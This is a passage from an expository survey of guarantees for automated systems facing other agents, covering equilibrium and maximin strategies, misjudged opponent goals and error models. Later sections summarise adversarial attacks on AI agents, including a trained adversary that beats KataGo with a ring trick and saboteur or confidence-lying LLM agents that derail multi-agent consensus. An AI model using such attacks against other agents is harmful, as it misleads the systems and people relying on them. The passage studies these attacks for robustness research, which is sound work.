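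| Rankings by automaton | Nash | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable, even with two players | *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* |

The open question in the fourth row concerns two or more other agents. With only one other agent, an exponential-time algorithm exists. Brice also reports that no algorithm can decide the non-cooperative form for agents that must keep an energy budget from running out, and that nobody knows whether one can for agents that care about a long-run average.

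### CROSSING and the advantage of announcing first

The non-cooperative form makes CROSSING solvable in several incompatible ways. Suppose the system commits to driving at step 1. The other driver prefers waiting to colliding, so every best reply involves waiting at step 1 and crossing later, and the system gets across safely. If the system instead commits to waiting until the other vehicle has gone, every best reply involves going at some point, and the system again gets across. Committing to driving at step 7 also works.

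The assumption that "the other driver will not go at step 7" looked arbitrary when a designer had to write it by hand. Under the equilibrium assumption, it follows from the other driver's own interest, provided that the driver knows the system's plan. In Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin's model, for example, the system announces its strategy at the start and cannot change it afterwards. That is plausible for a published protocol, but at a junction the other driver may not know what the approaching car's software will do.

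The formal condition treats these solutions as equally good, but they fail differently when the announcement doesn't get through. A system that has committed to step 1 collides with anyone else who goes at step 1, while a system that waits for the other vehicle never collides and at worst sits at the line forever. If the other driver is also a machine whose designer used the same method, both vehicles may commit to step 1, and then they are certain to crash even though each design is correct given its assumption. The assume-admissible rule guarantees that independently built solutions work together, but rational synthesis does not.

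If neither driver can commit, even perfect rationality doesn't rule out a crash. Take a single round of CROSSING in which crossing is worth 1, waiting is worth 0 and a collision costs 10. There are two equilibria without randomness, in each of which one vehicle moves and the other waits. The third is mixed. If the other vehicle moves with probability $q$, the system expects

$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot(-10) = 1-11q$$

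from moving and 0 from waiting. It is willing to randomize only if the two are equal, so $q = 1/11$, and by symmetry the system also moves with probability 1/11. They collide with probability $1/121$, or about 0.8%. About 83% of the time nobody crosses, and each vehicle's expected payoff is 0, exactly what it would get by always waiting.

The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which of the three equilibria the drivers will play. If each driver expects the one that favours itself, both move and collide.

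The mixed equilibrium also responds strangely to changes in the payoffs. Suppose the designer changes the system's payoff for a collision from −10 to −1,000, while the other driver's payoffs stay the same. In the new mixed equilibrium, the system still moves with probability 1/11, because that keeps the other driver indifferent. Collisions become much rarer, but only because the other driver now moves with probability 1/1,001.

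Ganzfried (2022) analyzes the game of Chicken in *Safe Equilibrium*. Two drivers head for a single-lane bridge, and each gets a payoff of −10 if they crash. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver stays on course with probability 0.1. Ganzfried then supposes that the opponent is rational with some probability and otherwise does whatever hurts the driver most. The equilibrium strategy remains a good choice as long as the chance of a harmful opponent is at most 10%. Above that, the driver should always swerve. Ganzfried adds that an opponent can be harmful without being malicious or stupid, since it may have computed a different equilibrium or value the outcomes differently than the driver's analysis suggests.

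### Playing the equilibrium against guaranteeing its value

Besides assuming that other agents are in equilibrium, game theorists also advise the system to play its own part of the equilibrium. In one-shot CROSSING, a system that followed this advice would move with probability 1/11, which would leave the other driver indifferent between moving and waiting. An opponent could therefore always move without lowering its expected payoff, and it would then collide with the system 9% of the time.

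Robert Aumann's example, which Tennenholtz (2011), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, builds on, shows the problem in its purest form. The system picks a row, the other agent picks a column, and each cell lists the system's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

The only equilibrium is for both agents to choose each option half the time, which gives each of them 3 on average. But if the system does this while the other agent always picks Right, the system gets only $(4+0)/2 = 2$. The other agent still gets 3, so it has no incentive to avoid this.

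The system could instead choose Top with probability 3/4. Its expected payoff is then $\tfrac34\cdot 2+\tfrac14\cdot 6=3$ against Left and $\tfrac34\cdot 4+\tfrac14\cdot 0=3$ against Right. This is the maximin strategy, the one with the best worst case, and it guarantees the equilibrium payoff without any assumption about the other agent. The system also needs to know only its own payoffs to compute it, whereas its equilibrium mix depends on the other agent's payoffs because it must keep that agent indifferent.

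Tennenholtz proves that this is no coincidence. Take any game with two options per player, no dominated options and no ties between a player's options, and let $a$, $b$ (top row) and $c$, $d$ (bottom row) be the system's payoffs. If the maximin strategy mixes both options, it guarantees

$$\frac{ad-bc}{a-b-c+d},$$

which is also what the system gets in a Nash equilibrium. Aumann's numbers give $-24/-8 = 3$.

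The same thing happens in a larger game of Ganzfried's, where a guard chooses one of three targets to defend and an attacker chooses one to attack. With his payoffs, the guard's equilibrium mix yields about −0.96 on average, but the guard's average falls to about −3.06 if the attacker always attacks the first target, which doesn't lower the attacker's own payoff. The maximin mix guarantees the guard an average of about −0.96 whatever the attacker does.

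When the maximin strategy picks a single option rather than randomizing, it can guarantee less than an equilibrium would yield. Tennenholtz gives a game in which the maximin strategy guarantees 50 and the only equilibrium yields 52. The difference is small, and the equilibrium strategy could yield as little as 45 if the other agent deviates.

A more serious objection is that the equilibrium in these comparisons may be a poor one. In one-shot CROSSING, waiting matches the mixed equilibrium's payoff of 0, but the system gets 1 in the equilibrium where the other vehicle lets it through. The same problem arises in Tennenholtz's example, where two users each choose between a fast line and a slower one for sending messages. If both pick the same line, each gets half its value. When the slow line is worth 80% of the fast one, the maximin strategy guarantees two-thirds of the fast line's value, which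 equals the mixed equilibrium's payoff. But if the users take different lines, which is also an equilibrium, one gets the fast line's full value and the other gets 80% of it. The system therefore gives up a lot by playing safe if the agents have a reliable way to agree on who takes which line, and very little if they don't.

Tennenholtz also measures the loss in games with many agents. When many users share two lines and the slow line is worth at least half as much as the fast one, a user can guarantee at least 8/9 of its equilibrium payoff by choosing the fast line with a fixed probability. For two lines of any speeds, the share is at least 3/4. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, a bidder can guarantee roughly 37% of its equilibrium payoff. The auction result assumes that the other bidders' valuations are independent and uniformly distributed, and that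 nobody bids more than the item is worth to them. Tennenholtz excludes higher bids because other strategies dominate them, so the guarantee doesn't cover a rival willing to overpay to keep the item from the system.

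## How does the guarantee fail when an opponent's goals or skill are misjudged?

A bidder who overpays to keep an item from the system may be rational but want something the designer left out of the analysis. Any guarantee based on dominance or equilibrium depends on assumptions about the other agents' goals. If those assumptions are wrong, the proof is still valid, but it may not apply to the agents the system meets.

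### The wrong goal

In CORRIDOR, the designer assumed that the other agent wants the robot to visit Passage infinitely often. If the other agent instead doesn't care what the robot does, all plays are equally good for it. No strategy then dominates another, so the set $B$ of admissible strategies contains every strategy, including waiting forever. The robot's specification is therefore unrealizable, as in the worst-case analysis. Assuming equilibrium doesn't help either, as with the agent that only cared about Junction.

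Now suppose that the other agent wants to stop the robot from visiting Goal infinitely often. Waiting forever achieves this whatever the robot does, while any plan that eventually gives way fails if the robot sets off. Waiting forever therefore dominates every such plan and is the only admissible strategy. The robot's guarantee covers only plans that eventually give way, so it does not cover the strategy this agent will choose.

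The mistake does the robot little harm, since being stuck at Junction is no worse for it than parking. In CROSSING, such a mistake can cause a crash. The system could drive across at step 1 when the other driver faced a fine for going first. If that driver is exempt from the fine, as an ambulance driver might be, going at step 1 is admissible for them again and the two vehicles may collide.

A designer who is unsure of the other agent's goal can list several possible goals and look for one strategy that works against every strategy admissible under any of them. Adding a goal can enlarge $B$ but never shrink it, and if the list includes indifference, $B$ contains every strategy.

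Observing the other agent's behaviour doesn't settle what its goal is or how skilled it is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of a goal and a "planner", the procedure that turns the goal into actions. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any goal, given a suitable planner. Suppose the other agent at Junction has always waited. It may want the robot stuck and plan well, or it may want the robot to get through but plan so badly that it reliably chooses the worst action. It may also have no goal and wait out of habit.

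More data cannot separate these explanations, because they fit equally well even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that for any plausible account of an agent's goal and planner, there is an account of similar complexity with the opposite goal. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about the goal or the planner that observation cannot supply.

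Unless designers know everything another agent would do, they need its goals to predict what it will do in situations no log covers. Different goals can fit the same logs but predict different behaviour elsewhere. An agent that has given way to an empty robot a hundred times may want robots to get through, or it may be waiting for one with a valuable load. Both are consistent with rationality, which doesn't restrict an agent's behaviour until someone specifies its goals. That specification has to draw on evidence beyond past behaviour, such as a published objective or a known fine.

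### Goals that are almost right

The designer may also know what the other agent wants but misjudge how much. Balachander, Guha and Raskin (2020), in *Fragility and Robustness in Mean-payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games*, study games in which the system announces its strategy and the other agent then replies as it likes. In their example, the system can announce L, expecting to earn 10, or R, which earns it 8. After L, the other agent has a second reply that is worth almost as much to it as the expected one but leaves the system with 0. If the designer's payoff estimates are off by up to 0.6, the second reply may be worth 9.55 to the other agent and the expected one only 9.45. A rational agent then picks the second, and the system gets 0 instead of 10.

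Worst-case guarantees don't have this weakness. Balachander and colleagues prove that a strategy that guarantees an average payoff of $c$ against every opponent still guarantees at least $c-\delta$ when the payoffs are off by at most $\delta$.

Aumann's two-by-two game, in which the maximin strategy guaranteed the system 3, shows how fragile an announced strategy can be. Suppose the system announces that it will play Top with probability $p$, and the other agent believes it. The other agent then expects $6p$ from Left and $4-2p$ from Right, so it prefers Left if $p$ is above 1/2. The system gets $6-4p$ if the other agent picks Left and $4p$ if it picks Right. The system's best announcement is therefore $p=1/2$, which gets it 4 if the other agent picks Left. But $p=1/2$ is also the system's equilibrium mix, so the other agent is indifferent, and the system gets only 2 if that agent picks Right.

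Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that if both agents' payoffs come from a continuous random distribution, then with probability one the system has a single best strategy to announce. Either that strategy is a single option and no tie among the other agent's best replies can hurt the system, or it is a mixture of options and the other agent has another best reply that leaves the system worse off. The best mixture usually lies on the boundary where the other agent would switch replies, because anywhere else the system could earn more by adjusting its probabilities slightly.

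The remedy is to keep away from the boundary. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, choose the announcement that does best when the other agent may pick any reply within $\delta$ of its best, including the one that is worst for the system. In Aumann's game, picking Right costs the other agent $8p-4$, so announcing $p = 1/2+\delta/8$ makes Right too expensive. The system then earns $4-\delta/2$:

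| Mistakes guarded against ($\delta$) | Probability of Top | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.51 | 3.96 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 3.50 |
| 2 or more | 0.75 | 3.00 |

The last row is the maximin strategy, so in this game increasing $\delta$ gradually moves the guarantee from assuming a perfectly rational opponent to assuming the worst case. Gan and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the payoff lost to this protection is at most proportional to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The protection applies whether the other agent departs from the expected reply because the designer has its payoffs wrong, because it misreads the announcement, or because it can't find its best reply. However, even approximating the robust announcement closely is NP-hard, while finding the ordinary one is easy.

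A strategy with margin $\delta$ keeps its guarantee only while mistakes stay below $\delta$, and it can lose most of the guaranteed payoff as soon as they exceed it. For example, if the system announces $p=0.51$, an agent willing to give up more than 0.08 can pick Right and leave the system with 2.04.

### Opponents that make mistakes

The usual model of limited skill is noisy rationality, in which an agent chooses action $a$ with probability

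$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}.$$

Here $U(a)$ measures how well the action serves the agent's goals, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks better actions over worse ones. At $\beta=0$ the agent chooses uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfect rationality. For any finite $\beta$, every action has a positive probability, so a guarantee has to be probabilistic, such as "the play satisfies $P$ with probability at least 99%".

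With two options whose utilities differ by $\Delta$, the agent picks the worse one with probability $1/(1+e^{\beta\Delta})$. For $\beta\Delta=7$ this is about 0.09% per encounter. If a system depends on the other agent choosing correctly, and encounters are independent, the chance of at least one bad choice in 1,000 encounters is $1-(1-0.00091)^{1000}$, or about 60%:

| $\beta\Delta$ | Bad choice in one encounter | At least one in 1,000 encounters |
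|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67% | 99.9% |
| 7 | 0.09% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 4.4% |
| 14 | 0.00008% | 0.08% |

The error rate falls exponentially with $\beta\Delta$, so raising $\beta\Delta$ by about 2.3 allows ten times as many encounters at the same total risk. For the same reason, overestimating $\beta\Delta$ can greatly understate the risk. If the other agent cares half as much as the designer thinks, $\beta\Delta$ is 3.5 instead of 7, and the error rate is 2.9% instead of 0.09%. Skill makes an opponent more predictable, but it makes the system safer only if the designer has the goal right. If the designer has the goal backwards, $\Delta$ is negative, and an agent with $\beta\Delta=-7$ makes the harmful choice 99.9% of the time.

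An opponent whose goal is misjudged can look unskilled. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses the formula to predict how a person will walk through a room where a small drone is flying. The drone's model assumes that the person is heading straight for a known spot. When the person steps around a spill that the model doesn't include, they look irrational, and a drone that still relies on its predictions may fly dangerously close. The paper therefore interprets $\beta$ as the drone's confidence in its model, which the drone can update in flight, rather than as a measure of the person's rationality.

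The two-option formula also understates the risk if there are many ways to go wrong. With $\beta\Delta=7$ and ten equally bad options instead of one, the chance of a bad choice is 0.9%. But an online study in *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) found that people don't treat similar options as fully separate. When participants could go around an obstacle by one route on the left or one on the right, 47.5% went left. When two similar routes were added on the right, the formula predicted that 23% would go left, but 41% did. Counting every variant of a bad move as a separate option therefore probably overstates the risk, while counting them all as one may understate it slightly.

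Quantal response equilibrium, introduced in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995), is the corresponding concept for several agents who all make mistakes and allow for one another's. It often fits experimental data well. But *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that if the modeller can choose the distribution of errors freely, the concept can reproduce any behaviour that gives every option some probability, in any one-shot game. So assuming that agents are "usually rational" doesn't restrict their behaviour until somebody specifies the errors, just as assuming that they are "rational" doesn't restrict it until somebody specifies their goals. The exponential formula does specify the errors, but a designer who estimates $\beta$ from a few hundred observations has probably never seen the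 one-in-a-thousand mistake that the safety calculation is about.

### Mistakes that are not independent

The 60% figure depends on the 1,000 encounters being independent. Real mistakes tend to be systematic, as Armstrong and Mindermann note for people, and even more so for copies of one AI model, which tend to make the same choice in the same situation.

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model face identical situations, and the model errs in 0.09% of situations. If one copy errs, they all do. The expected number of bad choices is about 0.9, the same as if the copies erred independently, but the chance of at least one bad choice is 0.09% instead of 60%. For a system that can cope with nine bad choices but not ten, the risk of failure is roughly one in 20 million if errors are independent and one in 1,100 if they are fully correlated. Assuming independence is therefore too optimistic for any safeguard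 that relies on most of the other agents choosing correctly. It also makes test results look stronger than they are, since a thousand successful trials with copies in nearly identical situations are closer to one trial than to a thousand.

Independence fails in a different way if an opponent is searching for the system's weak point. An attacker who can try out situations in advance has a 60% chance of finding one in which the model errs within 1,000 attempts, and can then recreate that situation every time. The average error rate then no longer predicts how often the system will fail. If the attacker is the other agent itself, its harmful actions are deliberate, and the formula makes them look unlikely only because it assumes that the agent doesn't want them. Brenguier and colleagues make the general point that a strategy optimized for expected behaviour gives no guarantee once the actual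 behaviour differs.

The guarantee also depends on whether the opponent's mistakes are independent from round to round. If the hostile agent in CORRIDOR lets the robot through by mistake with probability 0.09% in each round, independently of earlier rounds, the robot gets into Passage after about 1,100 rounds on average and reaches Goal infinitely often with probability one. If the agent instead errs only in choosing its plan, and then sticks to that plan, it waits forever with probability 99.9%. A program with a fixed rule to wait is more like the second agent, so a designer should be wary of a guarantee that depends on the opponent's occasional slips.

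### Equilibrium concepts that allow for mistakes

In an approximate equilibrium, no agent can gain more than some small amount $\varepsilon$ by switching alone. This extends the idea of nearly best replies to several agents, and it allows any mistake, even a malicious one, that loses the agent at most $\varepsilon$. How much protection it gives depends on how much the other agents have to lose. If the robot's passage in CORRIDOR is worth 100 to the other agent and $\varepsilon$ is 1, that agent may wait forever with probability at most 1%, so a robot that sets off reaches Goal with probability at least 99%. If the passage is worth only 1, the other agent may always wait forever, and the robot has no guarantee. A stricter version of the concept requires every option that an agent ever uses to be within $\varepsilon$ of its best option, which would rule out even the 1% chance in the first case.

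Trembling-hand perfection allows for rare mistakes, however severe. Reinhard Selten proposed it in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) because his earlier concept, subgame perfection, left some difficulties with parts of a game that the players never reach. Under the definition in *Distance-based Equilibria in Normal-Form Games* (Acar and Meir, 2020), each agent's strategy must remain a best reply along some sequence in which the others' mistakes become ever rarer but every option always has some chance of occurring. This removes the empty threat in CORRIDOR because, if the robot means to park but has even a tiny chance of going to Junction by mistake, planning to wait forever is worse for the other agent than planning to give way.

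But the definition requires only one such sequence to exist, and the mistakes in it shrink towards zero. Truly perfect equilibrium requires the strategies to withstand every such sequence, and some games have no equilibrium that does. In an $\varepsilon$-robust equilibrium, each agent's choice must remain its best as long as every other agent departs from its planned choice with probability less than a fixed $\varepsilon$. *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (Marchesi and Gatti, 2020) extends Selten's idea to agents who receive coordinated recommendations, but these agents still make mistakes independently at each decision point, so the model leaves out shared errors.

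All the concepts based on trembles test whether an agent would still want to follow its strategy, not whether the system's specification still holds. In one equilibrium of one-shot CROSSING, the system moves and the other vehicle waits. With the earlier payoffs, moving stays the system's best choice as long as the other driver moves by mistake with probability below 1/11. This equilibrium is therefore robust to errors of up to about 9%, but at that error rate the system would collide in about 9% of encounters. Protection from agents that deviate arbitrarily is a stricter requirement, and Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina (2024) report in *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* that many games cannot meet it.

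## Do learned agents behave as rational opponents would?

Experiments are needed to find out how often real opponents fall outside the set $B$ that a designer would choose. Learned agents, whose behaviour comes from training instead of hand-written rules, suit such experiments well because researchers can run them thousands of times and train other agents to look for their weaknesses. The board game Go is the simplest case because we know that each player wants to win and that one player's win is the other's loss.

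### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

In a two-player zero-sum game like Go, assuming a worst-case opponent or a rational one should make no difference, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees its value against every opponent, including foolish ones. The strongest Go programs learn by self-play, in which they play copies of themselves and adjust to win more often. If self-play took them close enough to an equilibrium, no odd style of play could beat them reliably.

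In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, even though human amateurs can beat the adversary. It gets KataGo to form a closed ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo misjudges such rings, but human novices can defend against the trick after a short explanation.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They assume that the attacker trains an adversary against a copy of a Go program, the victim, which does not learn during the attack. The attacker can query the victim's neural network on any position but cannot see its weights. The adversary only has to beat this victim, not play Go well in general.

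The simplest defence is to add positions from the known attack to the victim's training. KataGo's developer has done this since December 2022, at first in 0.08% of self-play games and later in a few tenths of a percent. A more systematic defence alternated between training the victim and training the adversary. In each of nine rounds, the victim trained against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against the improved victim. The third defence was to change the type of neural network. KataGo's developer suspected that its convolutional network judges groups of stones by local patterns that fail for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, and it won two of three games against professionals.

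The first two defences worked against the attacks that the victims had trained on. KataGo with the extra positions never lost to the original adversary, and each victim in the arms race quickly learned to win over 95% of its games against the adversary from the round before. New adversaries won anyway:

| Defence | How the adversary wins | Victim's search per move (visits) | Adversary's win rate |
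|---|---|---|---|
| Extra positions (December 2023 network) | Victim gives stones away | 512 | 91% |
| Extra positions (December 2023 network) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra positions (May 2024 network) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Arms race, new adversary | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Arms race, same adversary | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Arms race, last adversary of the series | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

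Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and it plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits. The adversary that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the compute used to train KataGo. The one that made KataGo give stones away used 6%. It set up positions in which KataGo sacrificed two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. A human expert could also carry out several of the attacks by hand.

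Deeper search gives victims some protection, but not reliably. It cut one adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%, while other adversaries won between 42% and 78% of their games against victims that searched much more deeply.

The transformer's losses suggest that the type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining explanation. A program that plays only against itself meets opponents that match its strength and reasoning, so it may never learn to answer plans they would not try.

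Training against a known adversary teaches the victim to handle that attacker and close variants of it. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to beat them. But the retrained victim could still be beaten by another ring attack with a slightly different shape, which a human would handle in the same way. KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to the program's training in February 2024, and the next adversary still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more attacks, or using methods that aim more directly at an equilibrium, as some programs for poker and the board game Stratego do. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning while it is under attack.

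Although the adversary loses to amateurs, its strategy is close to a best reply to KataGo, which is what a rational opponent with access to KataGo would choose. A designer who takes "rational" to mean "plays like a strong player" therefore leaves out some of the most dangerous opponents.

### Adversaries that sabotage themselves

In a zero-sum game, an opponent that hurts the system also helps itself. When the agents share a goal, hurting the system means hurting oneself, and training against the worst possible opponent stops being useful. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, explain why with a small game. In the version below, the system picks a row, its partner picks a column, and both receive the payoff in the cell:

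| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If training rewards the partner for minimizing the system's payoff, the partner learns to pick E, which lowers its own payoff as much as the system's. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage. Since the system gets −1 whatever it does, it learns nothing from playing against such a partner.

Their remedy is to restrict the adversary to strategies that are a best reply to at least one strategy the system could play. C is a best reply to A, and D is a best reply to B, but E is never a best reply. If the system always picks A, the restricted adversary picks D, and the system can improve by picking B more often. Training settles when the system picks A and B equally often, which earns it 0.5 on average against any partner that is rational in this sense.

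In a one-shot game between two agents, the restriction rules out exactly the options that are strictly dominated by another option or by a mixture of options. It therefore builds into training the assumption that the other agent avoids strictly dominated strategies.

The method, rational policy gradient, enforces the restriction indirectly. The adversary trains only to maximize its own reward, in a copy of the game where its partner is a helper agent called a manipulator. The manipulator has the hostile objective, and is trained to play so that the adversary, by adapting to it, picks up habits that clash with the system's. The researchers discard the manipulator after training, which leaves an adversary that behaves sensibly with some partner but badly with the system.

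Lauffer and colleagues tested an agent trained by self-play against a rational adversary in Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare dishes together. In a small kitchen, two copies of the agent scored 240, but the agent scored only 4.6 when partnered with the adversary. It had learned to expect both agents to circle the kitchen clockwise. The adversary went counterclockwise, and each waited for the other to move out of the way. Going counterclockwise is just as reasonable, so a real partner might well do it, and a designer would want to know about the weakness. Agents from two earlier methods that also reward low joint scores instead stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner could not finish a dish.

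The paper also compares training methods in a game where two agents earn a reward for collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position. Each row below is an agent with a different training history. The last three columns show its average reward when it meets an adversary that trained specifically to exploit it:

| Agent's training | Reward at the end of training | Unrestricted adversary | Rational adversary that minimizes reward | Rational adversary that maximizes regret |
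|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against an unrestricted adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a rational adversary that minimizes reward | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational adversary that maximizes regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The regret-maximizing adversary searches for behaviour that another agent handles well but the victim does not. Training against an unrestricted adversary produced an agent that earned nothing with any partner, because the adversary did not collect coins. Training against either rational adversary produced much more robust agents. These experiments strongly support restricting the opponent, at least when the agents share a goal.

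The self-play agent lost almost no reward against the reward-minimizing adversary, but its reward fell to 0.16 against the other adversary. One failed attack is therefore weak evidence that an agent is robust.

Every agent still earned 0 against the unrestricted adversary, so none of this training protects against a partner that wants to do harm. This matters only if the system could have limited the damage, because training against an unrestricted adversary might then have taught it how. With option E, the system could do nothing about such a partner anyway.

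The restriction also has the same gaps as strict dominance, so it does not exclude an agent that plans to wait forever in CORRIDOR or a driver who pulls out at step 1 in CROSSING. In practice, Lauffer and colleagues also train the adversary a little with the partners it will later meet, which leaves it less free to behave badly in situations its manipulator never creates. For example, an agent that sometimes trains with a robot at Junction has a reason to learn to give way.

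### Language models that have to agree

Unlike these learned game players, language models receive their instructions in words, and a designer may have no reward function to inspect. Several groups have tested them on consensus, in which all the well-behaved agents must settle on the same answer even though some agents are Byzantine, meaning they may behave in any way, including maliciously. The results seem to contradict each other.

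Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to agree on one of those numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, the agents saw each other's proposals and justifications, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in groups of 4, 8 or 16.

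Even with no Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of the 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%, and the success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. If every agent instead ran an ordinary program that proposed the smallest number it had seen, all would agree after one exchange.

Berdoz and colleagues put between one and four saboteurs into a group of eight honest agents running Qwen3-14B. A single saboteur was enough to make successful agreement collapse. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely agreed on an invalid number, so the liveness property (eventually agree) failed while the safety property (never agree on an invalid number) largely held. The voting rule contributes to the failure when there are four saboteurs, because stopping takes two-thirds of the twelve agents, so all eight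 honest agents have to vote to stop. With one saboteur, six of the eight honest votes are enough, so the voting rule explains less of the failure.

These saboteurs were also weaker than the Byzantine agents in the theory. They had to send the same message to everyone, and the experiment used only one set of sabotage instructions, so a more capable attacker could presumably do more damage. The gap between the two Qwen models suggests that larger models might do better.

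Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Classical consensus algorithms need fewer than a third of the agents to be Byzantine, which allows at most two in a group of seven. Zheng and colleagues report that groups of seven language-model agents worked well even when six were Byzantine. The groups correctly answered between seven and nine of ten mathematics questions, depending on which agents could communicate with each other.

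But the six faulty agents were apparently not saboteurs. The experiment paired a stronger model with a weaker one, such as GPT-4o-mini with GPT-3.5-turbo, and used questions chosen because weaker models tend to get them wrong. If all six faulty agents had answered wrongly, at most one in seven first answers, or 14%, could have been right. In fact, 63% to 71% of the first answers to the mathematics questions were right, so on average more than three of the six "malicious" agents had the right answer before the discussion began. On a second set of questions, about which requests a model should refuse, only 23% to 34% of the first answers were right, and the groups' results ranged from one correct answer in ten to nine in ten.

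Zheng and colleagues also propose a method in which agents adopt the answers of more confident neighbours. One version asks the agents how confident they are. The other trains a classifier to read each agent's confidence from its internal activations. With the classifier, the groups answered every question correctly even though only one of the seven first answers was right. An agent cannot easily lie to the classifier, but using it requires access to the agent's internals, which a designer has only for their own agents.

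Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested what happens when an agent lies about its confidence. Their groups had four strong agents, two weaker honest agents and one adversary, which gave unreliable answers and always claimed to be 100% confident. On 30 commonsense questions, with GPT-5 as the strong model and all agents in contact, the average accuracy of the seven agents fell from 69.0% to 14.3% as the honest agents copied the adversary.

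In their alternative, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself and ignores the neighbours' claims about their own reliability. It then discards up to a fixed number of the answers it scored below its own and revises its answer using the rest. With this rule, average accuracy in the same setting stayed at about 69.5%.

Stronger models do not make up for a bad rule. In another test, four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol each solved every problem from a high-school mathematics competition when working alone. With three adversaries in the group, their accuracy fell from 100% to 10% under the rule based on stated confidence, but only to 93% under the rule in which each agent scores the answers itself.

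The studies asked different things of their groups and faced them with different faults:

| Study | Well-behaved agents | Faulty agents | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | 8 (Qwen3-14B) | 1 to 4 saboteurs | Agree on an arbitrary number | Agreement collapses with one saboteur |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1 stronger model | 6, apparently weaker models | Answer checkable mathematics questions | 70% to 90% correct |
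| Lee and colleagues, stated confidence | 4 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 3 that lie about their confidence | Answer checkable mathematics questions | Accuracy of the well-behaved agents falls from 100% to 10% |
| Lee and colleagues, own scoring | 4 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 3 that lie about their confidence | Answer checkable mathematics questions | Accuracy of the well-behaved agents falls from 100% to 93% |

The task makes the biggest difference. An agent that can check a mathematical answer can reject a wrong one however many others support it, so the number of faulty agents matters less. When agents have to agree on an arbitrary number, they have nothing to check, and the classical bound applies to this kind of situation. Tolerating six faulty agents out of seven on checkable questions therefore doesn't show that language models have overcome the bound.

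Lee and colleagues' rule depends on how well the agents judge answers, and an overconfident agent may reject its neighbours' correct answers. Lee and colleagues also tested only one kind of adversary, in groups of seven and nine.

### Language models in repeated games

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, language models that pursue their own payoffs eventually reach equilibrium without any special training.

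The proof concerns agents that play the same game repeatedly and see all past moves. Each agent starts with a finite list of strategies its opponent might be using and updates the probability of each after every round. It then draws one strategy at random according to those probabilities and plays a best reply to it. Kang argues that this describes a language model better than exact maximization does, because a model's output is a random sample. As evidence accumulates, the probabilities concentrate on strategies that are, for the agent's purposes, equivalent to the true one, so the random draw stops mattering. Play eventually stays close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

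The theorem holds only if each agent's list includes the opponent's true strategy. It also excludes some games that have no equilibrium without randomization, such as rock-paper-scissors. The first condition is harder to meet, because the opponents that worry a designer most are those nobody thought to include. KataGo's training had the same weakness, since it had not prepared the program for the ring attack.

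Kang tested the idea with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which two firms decide when to run promotions. Each game was run 20 times for at least 200 rounds, with play measured in rounds 190 to 200. When prompted to predict the opponent's next move and then respond, the two copies ended up in equilibrium play in all five games. The plain model, with its reasoning switched off, did so in four.

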